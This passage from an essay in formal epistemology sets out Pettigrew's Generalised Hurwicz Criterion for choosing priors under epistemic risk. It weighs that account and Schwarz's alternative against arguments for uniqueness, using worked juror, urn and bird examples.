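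Permissivists often appeal to cases where the evidence is sparse or complicated and nobody has found a principled way to settle on one credence. Pettigrew cites Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. In *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)*, on M-Phi, Pettigrew wants a positive argument for why there should be several rational answers, one that does not rest on the difficulty of finding a single answer.

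### Two places for an attitude to risk

Suppose a person with £40 turns down a bet on a fair coin that would win her £70 or lose her £30. One explanation is that a pound matters less to her the more pounds she has. If the value of her wealth is its natural logarithm, the expected value of accepting is about 3.50 and the value of refusing is about 3.69. The other explanation is that every pound matters equally to her, but she gives the bad outcome more weight than its probability.

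The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that the values people place on outcomes can't always explain their attitudes to risk. Many people would take £1 million for certain over an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. Both choices seem reasonable, but no way of valuing the sums of money gives both of them the higher expected value. Pettigrew concludes that some rational attitudes to risk belong in the decision rule and not in the values. For credences, he has to put them in the decision rule anyway, because all strictly proper scoring rules lead to the same advice.

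### From Maximin to the Generalised Hurwicz Criterion

In the late 1940s, a group of mathematicians and economists at the Cowles Commission in Chicago studied how to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Abraham Wald's rule, Maximin, scores each option by its worst case and picks the option with the highest score:

W(a) = the lowest value that option a can have

Maximin is extremely cautious. It prefers an option worth 1 or 1.01 to one worth 0.99 or 1,000, because the first option's worst case is better by 0.01.

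Leonid Hurwicz's rule also takes the best case into account. The chooser picks a number λ between 0 and 1, and scores each option by

H(a) = λ × (best value of a) + (1 − λ) × (worst value of a)

With almost any λ above 0, Hurwicz's rule gives the sensible answer in Wald's case. But it ignores everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose there are three possibilities, in which one option is worth 1, 1.01 and 1,000.01 and another is worth 0.99, 999.99 and 1,000. The first has a slightly better best case and a slightly better worst case, so Hurwicz's rule ranks it higher whatever λ is, although the second is worth about 1,000 in two of the three possibilities.

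Pettigrew's Generalised Hurwicz Criterion gives a weight to every rank. The chooser picks weights λ1, λ2, ..., λn that add up to 1, one for each possibility, and lists an option's values from the best, v1, to the worst, vn. The option's score is

H(a) = λ1 × v1 + λ2 × v2 + ... + λn × vn

A risk-averse person gives more weight to the worse cases, a risk-inclined person gives more weight to the better ones, and a risk-neutral person weights them all equally. Maximin is the special case in which the worst case gets all the weight.

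Pettigrew's criterion resembles an expected value, except that it assigns weights to the ranks of outcomes, from best to worst, rather than to the possibilities themselves. Rain therefore gets the worst-case weight when one judges a picnic and the best-case weight when one judges an umbrella, whereas an ordinary expected value would give it the same weight in both cases.

Pettigrew supports the criterion with a set of conditions on preferences, following a classic paper by the mathematician John Milnor. The most distinctive is Permutation Indifference, which says that rearranging an option's values among the possibilities makes it no better or worse. If a ticket pays 10 when one candidate wins an election, 2 when a second wins and nothing when a third wins, any other way of assigning the same three prizes to the three candidates is equally good. Pettigrew regards this as the least controversial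 condition for a person who has no evidence about the election. He also requires that an option be preferred if it is never worse than another and sometimes better. Every weight must therefore be above 0, and so, according to M-Phi, nobody's prior may give a possibility a credence of exactly 0.

### The priors that follow

Pettigrew applies the criterion to credences by treating each complete set of prior credences as an option and its accuracy as the option's value. A set's best case is the possibility in which it is most accurate.

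Suppose a juror considers only two possibilities, that the defendant is guilty and that he is innocent, and gives the best case a weight of 0.9 and the worst case 0.1. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.9 in guilt and 0.1 in innocence gets a penalty of 0.02 if he is guilty and 1.62 if he is innocent. The weighted penalty is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, which is the lowest possible. A credence of 0.5 in each gets 0.5, and certainty of guilt gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A credence of 0.1 in guilt and 0.9 in innocence also gets 0.18, because its best case is that he is innocent. The criterion therefore allows these two priors and no others.

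The answer is exactly 0.9 because of strict propriety. As long as the juror leans towards guilt, guilt is her best case and has a weight of 0.9, so her score for a credence is the penalty that someone with a credence of 0.9 in guilt would expect from it. By strict propriety, that person expects 0.9 to do best. If the juror instead gives the best case a weight of 0.3 and leans towards guilt, she scores her credences as someone who thought guilt only 0.3 probable would, so the less she leans, the better. The same is true if she leans towards innocence, so her only rational prior is 0.5. This holds for any best-case weight of one half or less.

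With three possibilities, a prior sometimes cannot match the weights. Weights of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) would require a credence of 1/6 in the most probable possibility and 2/3 in the second most probable, which is a contradiction. The criterion then averages the weights that are out of order. Here the first two average 5/12, so the prior is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6).

| Weights (best, middle, worst) | Rational prior | Ways to arrange it |
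|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.4, 0.35 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 3 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 6 |

The same averaging works for any number of possibilities. Weights of (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) give a prior with two credences of 1/4 and three of 1/6.

A uniform prior gives every possibility the same credence. Maximin requires it, since any other prior is less accurate than the uniform one in at least one possibility. Much milder forms of caution require it too, as the first two rows of the table show, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a slightly cautious person from an extremely cautious one. Bolder people's priors differ a good deal. Any prior that obeys the laws of probability and gives no possibility a credence of 0 is allowed by some set of weights, namely the prior's own credences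 in descending order.

The number of rational priors therefore depends on which weights are rational. Pettigrew judges weights by the ordinary choices they lead to. A person with weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) would choose an option worth 4, 1 or 0 over a guaranteed 2, since 4/2 + 1/3 is about 2.33, and he sees nothing irrational in that. A person whose best-case weight is above 0.999998 would give up a sure 999,998 for an option worth 1,000,000 in one of three possible cases and nothing in the others, and he finds that harder to defend. But he knows of no argument that establishes where reasonable boldness ends, and he leaves the question open. If there is a limit, the most extreme priors are irrational, but many others can still be rational.

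These results hold for every strictly proper scoring rule, a fact Pettigrew credits to Catrin Campbell-Moore. Under Babic's measure, the least risky credence for someone who uses the tornado rule is 0.42. In Pettigrew's theory, a cautious user of that rule still starts at 0.5, because Pettigrew also applies the rule to her credence that there will be no tornado, and the asymmetry cancels out.

This independence is convenient, but it leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by fear of error. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, objects that the weights don't depend on how bad the bad cases are. A person might prefer an option that yields $10,000 or $900,000 to one that loses $10,000 or gains $1 million, because she dreads a loss. She might also prefer $8,000 or $20,000 to $10,000 or $12,000, since she can't lose money either way. If dollars measure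 value, the first choice requires a best-case weight below 1/6 and the second requires one above 1/5. With money, one could reply that her dread belongs in the values, so that a loss counts for more than its size in dollars. With credences, changing the values in this way doesn't change the prior, since the log score penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does and yet leads to the same prior. If James's "horror of becoming a dupe" is a horror of being badly wrong, and not just a tendency to dwell on the worst case, it makes no difference to the prior in Pettigrew's theory.

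### Boldness without a direction

Suppose one juror is bold, with a best-case weight of 0.9, and another is cautious. Both learn of the fingerprint match from the first section, which moves the cautious juror from 0.5 to 0.75. The bold juror moves to about 0.96 if she started at 0.9, but to 0.25 if she started at 0.1. With the same evidence and the same attitude to risk, she could rationally end up nearly sure that the defendant did it or fairly confident that he didn't. Her boldness explains why her prior is far from 0.5, but not which side of 0.5 it is on.

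Pettigrew accepts this. He distinguishes permissivism between people, which allows two people with the same evidence to differ, from permissivism within a person, which allows one person several rational priors even when her attitude to risk is fixed. His theory is very permissive between people if every set of weights above 0 is rational. It is less permissive within a person, and how permissive depends on her weights. A cautious person has one rational prior, while someone with weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has six.

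On this theory, boldness and caution affect the prior, but hopefulness and fearfulness do not, at least if they mean expecting things to turn out well or badly. Hurwicz thought of λ as a measure of optimism. Pettigrew prefers to call it an attitude to risk, because optimism seems to be an opinion about what the world is like, and someone choosing a prior is not supposed to have opinions yet. Schwarz doubts that the weights measure an attitude to risk either. Someone who enjoys taking risks might still give the worst case a great deal of weight, because she thinks she is so unlucky that the worst will always happen.

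In Pettigrew's theory, the second juror from the first section, whose prior in the defendant's guilt was 0.2, is bolder than the first, whose prior was 0.5. She may seem more cautious because she is slower to think a man guilty. But her best-case weight is 0.8, so a prior of 0.8 in the defendant's guilt would have been equally rational for her. Reluctance to convict is a practical risk attitude and should not affect the choice of a prior.

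### How the possibilities are divided

Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew the names of three candidates in the 2020 American presidential election, Joe, Donald and Jo, and almost nothing else about it. If the boy is cautious, his credence that Joe will win should be 1/3 if he thinks of three possible winners, but 1/2 if he thinks first about whether Joe will win or lose. Pettigrew once argued that the boy should use the most detailed division of the possibilities his concepts allow, but has since rejected that argument.

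The same thing can happen in the jury room. A cautious juror who asks only whether the defendant is guilty or innocent starts with a credence of 0.5 in his guilt. Another, just as cautious, distinguishes between acting alone, acting with an accomplice and being innocent, so she starts at 2/3. After the fingerprint evidence, the first juror is at 0.75 and the second at about 0.86. Bold jurors have the same problem, since one who uses the three-way division with weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) can have a prior in guilt of 5/6, 2/3 or 1/2, depending on which weight she gives to each possibility.

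Pettigrew considers a condition, Coarse Grain Indifference, which says that preferences should stay the same when one merges possibilities that make no difference to the options. It sounds reasonable, but it contradicts the other conditions. Compare two tickets on the election:

Ticket A pays 10 if Joe or Donald wins, and nothing if Jo wins.

Ticket B pays 10 if Joe wins, and nothing otherwise.

By Permutation Indifference, A is as good as a ticket that pays 10 if Donald or Jo wins and nothing if Joe does. But we can also describe that ticket as paying 10 if Joe loses, and B as paying 10 if Joe wins. If we consider only whether Joe wins or loses, Permutation Indifference makes that ticket and B equally good. So A must be as good as B, even though A pays whenever B does and also pays if Donald wins.

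Pettigrew has to give up one of the conditions, and he chooses Coarse Grain Indifference. He argues that a risk-sensitive person could reasonably care whether there is a second-best case between the best and the worst. This is a fair point about options with three different values, but each of these tickets has only two. Without the condition, a person's prior can depend on how finely she thinks about a question, which has no obvious connection with her temperament. Two equally cautious people may therefore report different priors, such as 1/3 and 1/2.

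### From prior to posterior

The criterion is a poor way to update a prior on new evidence. If a person applies it again with the same weights over the same possibilities, it gives the same credences as before, as if she had learned nothing. If she applies it only to credences that assign the new evidence probability 1, then with some weights the result disagrees with Bayes's rule whichever strictly proper scoring rule she uses. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew proved that anyone who plans to depart from Bayes's rule could have had another prior and another plan that would together be more accurate whatever happened.

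The trouble extends beyond credences. Suppose a follower of Maximin can choose 3 for certain or an option worth 8 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She takes the 3. Then she can choose another certain 3 or an option worth 8 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, and she takes the 3 again. She ends up with 6, but the two options she refused would together have given her 8 whether or not it rained. Choosing a prior in parts is just as harmful. A juror who gives the best case a weight of 3/4 and considers guilt and innocence separately may settle on a credence of 1/4 in each, which don't add up to 1.

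Pettigrew's solution is to use the criterion for only one decision, the choice of an entire prior at the beginning. After that, the person has credences and can calculate expectations in the usual way. He adapts an argument by Dmitri Gallow, who proposes that learning something changes what a person values. Once she learns E, she no longer cares how accurate her credences would be in possibilities where E is false, and each of those counts for the same constant amount. If P is her prior, the part of her expected accuracy that depends on her new credences Q is

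the sum of P(w) × (accuracy of Q in w), over every possibility w in which E is true

Dividing this sum by P(E) doesn't change which Q is best, and it turns each P(w) into the probability of w given E. The result is the expected accuracy of Q, calculated using P conditional on E. By strict propriety, the best Q is therefore P conditional on E, the same credences that Bayes's rule gives.

A person's attitude to risk therefore affects her posterior only through her prior. Horowitz had asked why someone should choose her prior by one rule and make every later choice by another. Part of the answer is that expected value requires probabilities, and the superbaby has none. But in M-Phi's *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020), Pettigrew worried that maximizing expected value is a risk-neutral policy, and that a person who weighted the best case heavily when she had no probabilities would naturally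 want a risk-sensitive rule once she had some. Lara Buchak has developed such a rule, and the usual argument from expected accuracy to Bayes's rule fails under it. At the time, Pettigrew relied on his theorem with Briggs instead. In his book, he argues from work by Martin Peterson and Kenny Easwaran that a person who has credences should maximize expected value. That is hard to reconcile with his view that risk-averse choices are reasonable in Allais's lotteries, where the probabilities are known.

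Schwarz asks why only a person's initial attitudes to risk should count. The person could instead choose the prior that suits her present attitude and update it on everything she has learned. But a bold person's credences could then swing from one extreme to the other without any new evidence, because the criterion allows her several priors each time she chooses.

### Learning from an urn

Wayne Myrvold raised an objection that Pettigrew discusses at length. An urn contains four balls, and you know that it holds either one green and three purple or three green and one purple. You will draw a ball, put it back and draw again. There are eight possibilities, because the urn could be filled in two ways and the draws could turn out in four.

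A cautious person has a uniform prior, with a credence of 1/8 in each possibility. If her first ball is green, four possibilities remain, each with a credence of 1/4. The urn is mostly green in two of them, and the second ball is green in two of them, so her credence in each claim is still 1/2. She has learned the colour of one ball but nothing about the urn. Rudolf Carnap ran into the same problem when he tried to work out a single rational prior for inductive reasoning.

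The natural remedy is the Principal Principle, on which your credence in an outcome, given that its objective chance is x, should be x. If you think the two fillings equally likely and obey this principle, then drawing a green ball raises your credence that the urn is mostly green from 1/2 to 3/4, and your credence that the next ball will be green from 1/2 to 5/8. Pettigrew's criterion allows this prior only for people who put 9/16 of their weight on the two best of the eight cases. If the urn held eight balls, with seven of one colour, the figure would rise to 49/64. So by this measure, someone who learns from samples in the ordinary way takes a considerable epistemic risk, and more informative samples require her to take a greater one.

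The same weights also allow some very strange priors. One swaps the two fillings, giving a credence of 9/32 to the urn being mostly purple and both draws being green, but only 1/32 to the urn being mostly green and both draws being green. A person with this prior who drew a green ball would raise her credence that the urn was mostly purple to 3/4.

Pettigrew therefore considers a second version of the criterion, which ranks the possible objective chances instead of the individual possibilities. For each set of credences, one calculates the expected accuracy if the urn is mostly purple and if it is mostly green, then applies the weights to those two numbers. A cautious or risk-neutral person starts with equal credences in the two fillings, while a bold person with a weight of 0.8 on the better case starts with a credence of 0.8 in one of them. All of them learn normally from the draws.

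He does not claim that rationality requires this version. He thinks it is reasonable to care about how accurate your credences would be on average, given the chances, but also reasonable to care about their actual accuracy and to be cautious about it. So he accepts that a person who uses the first version, has a uniform prior and never learns anything about an urn by drawing from it may be fully rational. This is a serious drawback of the theory, since one would expect any account of rational belief to imply that she is irrational.

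### The seventeen green birds

Schwarz considers this the biggest flaw in the theory. He imagines you are stranded on an island and the first 17 birds you see are green. You should become fairly confident that the next one will be green. Your evidence doesn't rule out that it will be blue, yellow, red or white, so if you update by Bayes's rule, you can only favour green if your prior gave more credence to a world in which the pattern continues than to one in which it breaks. If those five colours are the only possibilities, a uniform prior over all sequences of colours gives you a credence of 1/5 that the next bird will be green, even after 17,000 green birds.

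Bold people can have priors that favour the continuation of patterns. But because of Permutation Indifference, the same boldness also allows a prior by which seeing 17 green birds makes it very likely that the next one is blue. The problem also arises for perception. The experience of walking in the rain should make a person think that it is raining, but Schwarz points out that a bold person could just as rationally have a prior by which that experience is a sign that Russia has invaded Mongolia.

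Schwarz says that Permutation Indifference "looks insane" to him, because it means caring as much about one's accuracy in bizarre, sceptical scenarios as in sensible ones. He also notes that the conditions Pettigrew sets don't distinguish his criterion from a rule that gives every possibility an equal probability and then applies Buchak's adjustment for risk. For a fixed list of possibilities the two rules are equivalent, so the criterion, which was supposed to avoid probabilities, behaves exactly as if it had started with equal ones. Suppose three possibilities each have a probability of 1/3, and a person treats a probability of 1/3 of getting the best outcome as if it were 1/2, and a probability of 2/3 of getting at least the second best as if it were 5/6. She then gives the best, second-best and worst outcomes weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which Pettigrew's criterion could assign directly.

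The chance-based version helps with the urn, but Schwarz argues that it doesn't help with the wider problem, because many questions don't involve well-defined chances. Even with the urn, it assumes that the draws are independent and that the chance of green is either 1/4 or 3/4 each time. If a person also considers chances that vary from one draw to the next, she can obey the Principal Principle and still treat a green ball as strong evidence that the urn is mostly purple.

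Pettigrew's defence is that a person without evidence has no justification for treating two possibilities differently. Schwarz thinks she does, because rationality requires giving less credence to sceptical scenarios even before any evidence comes in. They disagree about whether rationality only requires a person's credences to fit together or also requires particular credences. Pettigrew has good reason to be suspicious of requirements of the second kind, since Carnap, Keynes and others tried to identify the one correct prior and ran into great difficulty. But Schwarz only has to exclude priors on which green birds are evidence of blue ones, and it is much easier to be confident that those are irrational than that Permutation Indifference is true.

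### Schwarz's alternative

Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, starts instead with a limited range of rational priors. They all give low credence to sceptical scenarios, such as the birds seen so far being unrepresentative or trial witnesses being unreliable, but they differ in how low. After seeing 17 green birds, a cautious person might have a credence of 0.8 that the next will be green, and a bold person 0.9. After witnesses accuse a defendant, a cautious juror might have a credence of 0.8 in his guilt, and a bold one 0.9.

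Attitudes to epistemic risk select a prior from this range through the scoring rule, and for this purpose Schwarz drops strict propriety. He compares two rules, which depend on the credence c that a person gave to the possibility that turns out to be actual:

Absolute penalty: 1 − c

Cubic penalty: (1 − c)³

The cubic rule penalises small errors lightly and large ones heavily. A credence of 0.8 in the truth gets a penalty of 0.008, while a credence of 0.2 gets 0.512 and a credence of 0 gets 1. Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.8 that the world is regular and 0.2 that some sceptical scenario is true. Under the cubic rule, a credence of 2/3 in regularity has the lowest expected penalty. If she moved to 2/3, the credence with the lowest expected penalty would then be about 0.59, and repeated moves would take her towards 0.5. Under the absolute rule, she would minimise her expected penalty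 by moving straight to 1.

Each scoring rule has a fixed point, a prior that has the highest expected accuracy when calculated with its own probabilities. For the cubic rule this is the uniform prior, and for the absolute rule it is complete certainty that the sceptical scenarios are false. Schwarz thinks neither prior is rational, which suggests to him that neither rule is rational. A rational scoring rule would have one of the rational priors as its fixed point, and a person who used that rule should start with that prior.

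The best reason for strict propriety is that a person should be able to stand by her own credence. Schwarz's model partly satisfies this, since someone whose credence is at her rule's fixed point has no wish to change it. But when she updates on new evidence she will usually leave the fixed point, and she may then expect some other credence to be more accurate by the same rule. Schwarz must therefore limit the rule to the choice of priors, so he too must explain why a risk attitude that matters at the start doesn't matter later.

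A clear advantage of his model is that a change of attitude has only modest effects. Someone who becomes more cautious may lower her credence that the next bird will be green from 0.9 to 0.8, but she will never become confident that it won't be. The bold also trust patterns and testimony more than the cautious do, so a bolder juror is more inclined to convict if the witnesses accuse the defendant, and to acquit if they give him an alibi.

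The model is only a sketch, and Schwarz gives no example of a scoring rule with a sensible fixed point. It also assumes that several priors are rational, on the grounds that our standards don't seem to fix how low the credence in sceptical scenarios should be. Attitudes to risk explain how a person might choose among those priors, but not why there is more than one. A defender of uniqueness would deny that several priors are rational.

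### Whether anyone chooses a prior

In a 2025 review of Pettigrew's book, Babic objects that the theory presupposes that people can choose what to believe. He assumes that they can't, at least not in the way they choose what to do, and if so, there is no choice for a decision rule to guide. In his view, attitudes to epistemic risk can only help to evaluate credences that people already have. One can say that Alice's credences are riskier than Gigi's, or that someone who wanted as little risk as possible ought to have different ones, without offering a method for forming them. Babic's own measure of risk, described in the previous section, evaluates credences in this way.

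Pettigrew has an answer to part of this. He says his account of choosing a prior shouldn't be taken too literally, because he doesn't suppose that people actually go through the procedure. He requires that a person's preferences among priors fit some set of weights, and that she not rank any other prior above her own. For him, rational credences are those it would be rational to choose if one could. That is an evaluation too, and it can apply to a person who simply found herself with her prior.

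This makes it more important to know what a person's weights are. We can't infer them from her prior, because every prior that obeys the laws of probability and gives nothing a credence of 0 fits some weights, so almost everyone would meet the requirement that their prior fit their weights. Schwarz has a similar difficulty with the values that a person is supposed to place on accuracy, which he can understand only as a summary of the beliefs she is disposed to form. We could look at how she chooses between gambles with unknown odds, but that would be evidence of her attitude to practical risk, and people who are timid with money may well be bold in their opinions.

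## The case that evidence alone fixes the rational credence

Defenders of uniqueness think that a body of evidence supports each claim to a definite degree, and that a rational person's credence should match it. If so, an attitude to risk can't select one of several rational priors in the way Pettigrew and Schwarz describe, because there is only one. On this view, two jurors who reach credences of 0.75 and 0.43 from the same fingerprint match can't both be rational, though temperament may explain why they disagree.

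In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with everything she knows, and holds that each hypothesis has an objective probability given that evidence. Greco and Hedden point out that if such probabilities exist and credences ought to equal them, Uniqueness follows. People's evidential probabilities change as they learn, but all start from the same measure of how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation. Williamson's view implies that there is a correct starting point, but he gives no formula for it.

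Feldman argued from cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. A detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and he knows that only one of them is guilty. It would be odd to say that he may believe whichever he likes. He should suspend judgment or, in terms of credences, be equally confident of each man's guilt.

Permissivists reply that evidence is rarely so neatly balanced. One theory of the crime may be simpler while another explains more of the details, and nothing seems to determine how much each advantage should count. Greco and Hedden answer that there may be one correct weighing even though it is indeterminate which one it is, as it can be indeterminate where a hill begins. Alternatively, the rational response may be a whole range of credences held at once, such as everything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the same range for everyone.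 They also doubt that jurors ever share all their evidence, since each brings a lifetime of background experience, and they point out that people can be as rational as most of their neighbours and still fall short of the ideal. A draft book chapter, *The Case for Epistemic Options* (2026), defends permissivism by arguing that cases in which any of several competing attitudes would be rational are pervasive in our lives.

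### Reasoning and the pill

In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), White imagines a juror who thinks her evidence allows her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could form one of these beliefs by weighing the evidence carefully or by taking a pill that gives her one at random. Either way, she will consider her belief rational, so she seems to have no reason to prefer weighing the evidence. But taking a pill is an absurd way to find out whether a man is a murderer. White concludes that the evidence cannot allow both beliefs.

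Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by their own epistemic standards, which they expect to lead to the truth more reliably than other standards would. The pill might give the juror an opinion that only someone else's standards support. Strictly proper scoring rules back up Schoenfield's reply. Under the Brier score, a juror with a credence of 0.75 expects a penalty of about 0.19. If a pill has an equal chance of leaving her there or moving her to 0.43, she expects a penalty of about 0.24 from taking it, so she should refuse. A juror already at 0.43 should refuse too, since she expects a penalty of about 0.25 without the pill and 0.30 with it.

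This answer works for people who already have priors. Pettigrew's bold juror, choosing between a prior of 0.9 and one of 0.1, has no credences yet that would make one look more accurate than the other, so a pill would be as good a way to choose as any. She would not be neglecting her evidence, because she has none. But after the fingerprint match, only the pill will explain whether she leans towards guilt or innocence. White's argument is therefore much more troubling for a theory that allows one person several priors than for one that only allows different people to have different priors.

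White and others have also argued that the same evidence cannot point both towards a claim and towards its denial. Course notes from Middlebury College explain Schoenfield's answer by comparing each set of standards to a dial, and no single dial points both ways. A defender of uniqueness will say that only one of the dials is accurate, which returns to the original disagreement. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, think this is typical, and argue that the usual reasons for uniqueness either misunderstand permissivism or assume that it is false.

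### Deferring to rational people

Greco and Hedden start with the purpose of calling a belief rational. Nobody can investigate everything herself, so people need a way to identify whose opinions they should adopt. According to Greco and Hedden, judging someone's belief rational commits you to adopting it yourself, unless you have relevant evidence that she lacks.

If permissivism is true, you can't always defer to people you judge rational. Two experts with the same evidence might have rational credences of 0.6 and 0.8, and you can't adopt both. Even with one expert, it is unclear why you should adopt her credence if she gives simplicity more weight than you think it deserves. Schoenfield suggests deferring only to people who share your standards. Greco and Hedden object that rational people with other standards would then have no more influence on your opinions than irrational people, and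 you could no longer use judgments of rationality to decide whom to rely on.

A permissivist can reply that we can learn from a rational person without adopting her credence. Suppose a juror whose prior was 0.5 misses part of the trial, and a colleague whose prior was 0.2 tells her that the evidence has brought her to 0.87. If the absent juror knows her colleague's prior, she can work out that the evidence was 27 times more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. She should then move from her own prior to 0.96, relying completely on her colleague's handling of the evidence. An irrational colleague's report would have been useless to her, so the judgment that someone is rational still has a use.

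Levinstein proposed a narrower principle that applies only to people who are certain that their own credences are irrational. If such a person learns that some other set of credences is a rational response to her evidence, she must adopt it. Even this principle makes contradictory demands if she thinks that two different sets might both be rational. David Thorstad replied with a moral comparison. If you can save John or James from drowning, but not both, learning that it is permissible to save James does not oblige you to save him, since you may save John instead. Likewise, learning that some credences are rational might only permit you to adopt them.

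Pettigrew argues that credences differ from actions in this respect, because every permissible act is better than every impermissible one, whereas a rational credence may be far less accurate than an irrational one. He agrees that if you had planned to save neither man, knew that this was wrong, and just as time ran out learned only that saving James was permissible, you would have to save James. But consider someone who incoherently has a credence of 0.1 in a claim and 1 in its denial, and who learns that credences of 0.95 and 0.05 would be rational. If the claim is false, her current Brier penalty is 0.01, while the penalty for the rational credences would be about 1.81. She has good reason to repair her credences, but not to adopt those particular rational ones.

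Pettigrew also doubts that people need the concept of rationality to choose informants, since reliability is what they care about. And nobody thinks that we must adopt a rational person's preferences. Greco and Hedden explain why beliefs are different by saying that truth is a standard for everyone's beliefs, while preferences may be correct only relative to the person who has them. Pettigrew answers with two mountaineers who assign the same values to success and failure on Annapurna but differ in their attitude to risk, so that only one wants to climb. Neither has to defer to the other. If attitudes to epistemic risk may also differ, two people with the same evidence don't have to defer to each other's credences either. But whether those attitudes may differ is the original question, so the practice of deference can't settle it.

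### The edge of the permitted range

Schultheis (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, supposes that the evidence permits a juror, Matt, to have any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 in the defendant's guilt. Matt can't tell exactly where the range ends. Suppose he thinks the lower limit might be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A credence of 0.4 is rational in all three cases, but 0.3 is rational in only two. Schultheis argues that it is irrational to adopt a credence that may be irrational when you know of one that certainly isn't. Matt should therefore not have a credence of 0.3, even though it was supposed to be permitted. The same argument applies to the edge of any other range.

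The argument does not affect uniqueness. If 0.5 is the only rational credence, Matt may be unsure that it is rational, but he is not sure that any other credence is rational either. The argument also does not affect extreme permissivism, which allows every prior that obeys the laws of probability, because that range has no edge for Matt to worry about. It applies to moderate positions, including a version of Pettigrew's theory that excludes the most reckless attitudes to risk.

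Bradley (2020) replies in *Uniqueness and Modesty* that Matt should be certain about every credence in the range or about none. He should probably be certain about none, because he might have taken a drug that disrupts his reasoning without his noticing, and in that case even 0.5 could be irrational. Direct access to the principles of rationality might justify certainty about 0.5, but it should also show him that 0.3 is permitted. Bradley leans towards uniqueness himself, but he thinks Schultheis's argument depends on an implausible mixture of certainty and doubt.

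The middle of the range may still look safer to Matt, since he will be more confident that 0.5 is rational than that 0.3 is. But this is an objection only if people should always adopt the credence most likely to be rational, and that rule is doubtful even if uniqueness is true. A juror might think there is a 40% chance that the one rational credence is 0.1, and a 20% chance each that it is 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9. Under that rule, she should adopt 0.1, although she thinks the rational credence is probably at least 0.8.

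Pettigrew questions whether Matt should care so much about being certain that he is rational. Suppose that Matt's attitude to epistemic risk is to accept any credence whose worst possible Brier penalty is at most 0.98. This permits credences from 0.3 to 0.7, but Matt is sure only that his limit is at least 0.72, which permits 0.4 to 0.6. A credence of 0.3 could give him a penalty as low as 0.18, whereas the lowest possible with 0.4 is 0.32. He might reasonably accept some risk of being irrational for the chance of being more accurate. Pettigrew adds that if Matt's attitude to risk determines what is rational for him, it does so whether or not he knows what that attitude is.

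*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects to the range on different grounds, arguing that permissivists must explain why it ends where it does but can't. Pettigrew holds that the limits of the range depend on how bold a person can reasonably be, which he leaves open. Permissivists may be unable to explain why a credence of 0.29 is irrational and 0.3 isn't, but defenders of uniqueness have a similar problem, because they can't easily explain why everyone should have a credence of 0.5 and nobody 0.51.

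Horowitz raises a related problem about the value of being rational. If the rational credences in a claim run from 0.6 to 0.8, someone at 0.8 expects the irrational credence of 0.81 to be more accurate than the rational credence of 0.7, so it is hard to see what is good about staying within the range. Pettigrew replies that for every credence outside the range, there is one inside it that everyone with a rational credence expects to be more accurate. In this example, they all expect 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.81. He admits that this will only impress someone who already cares what people with rational credences expect, but he thinks the same is true if only one credence is rational.

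### Changing priors without new evidence

White also objected that if several credences are rational, nothing seems to stop a person from switching between them at will. Pettigrew considers a man with no evidence to whom the Generalised Hurwicz Criterion allows three different priors. If the man adopts all three in quick succession, he seems irrational, although he never has an irrational credence. Michael Bratman calls the same behaviour with intentions "brute shuffling".

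Pettigrew's answer depends on whether the man still relies on his prior. If he does, and he has no new evidence, abandoning it would be irrational, because strict propriety ensures that the prior has the highest expected epistemic utility by its own probabilities. But he could also stop deferring to it, return to the position of someone with no credences, and apply the criterion again. Pettigrew calls the decision to do this arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because the man is deciding whether to keep the point of view from which he makes decisions.

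People rarely abandon their priors in this way. Doing so would mean revising opinions about thousands or even millions of possibilities, and Pettigrew thinks it usually takes something like a psychological crisis. So when we hear about the man who keeps switching, we assume he still relies on each prior as he leaves it, and we judge him irrational.

In his review of Pettigrew's book, Babic finds it hard to distinguish a change that counts as an update from one that counts as a fresh start. The difficulty is serious because almost any change can be described either way. Suppose that a juror's credence in guilt falls from 0.75 to 0.43 without any new evidence. She may have mishandled the fingerprint evidence, or she may have exchanged a prior of 0.5 for one of 0.2 and updated it perfectly on the same evidence. Pettigrew's theory allows a cautious person only a prior of 0.5, so knowing that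 she was cautious would rule out the second explanation if he didn't also let people abandon their attitudes to risk. The only remaining difference is whether she was still relying on her old prior when she abandoned it, and she may not know that herself.

Greco and Hedden make the objection practical. Suppose you believe that the Democrats will win an election, you will have to bet on it in a week, and you could take a pill that would make you believe that the Republicans will win. You should refuse, because you expect the pill to lose you money. Greco and Hedden argue that it is therefore instrumentally irrational to be indifferent about whether you will keep your present standards. A permissivist can accept this, because your confidence in the Democrats explains your refusal even if confidence in the Republicans would also be rational. But it follows that a person who relies on her prior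 has a strong reason to prevent herself from ever abandoning it, even though Pettigrew's fresh start may not be irrational when it happens.

### Irrelevant influences

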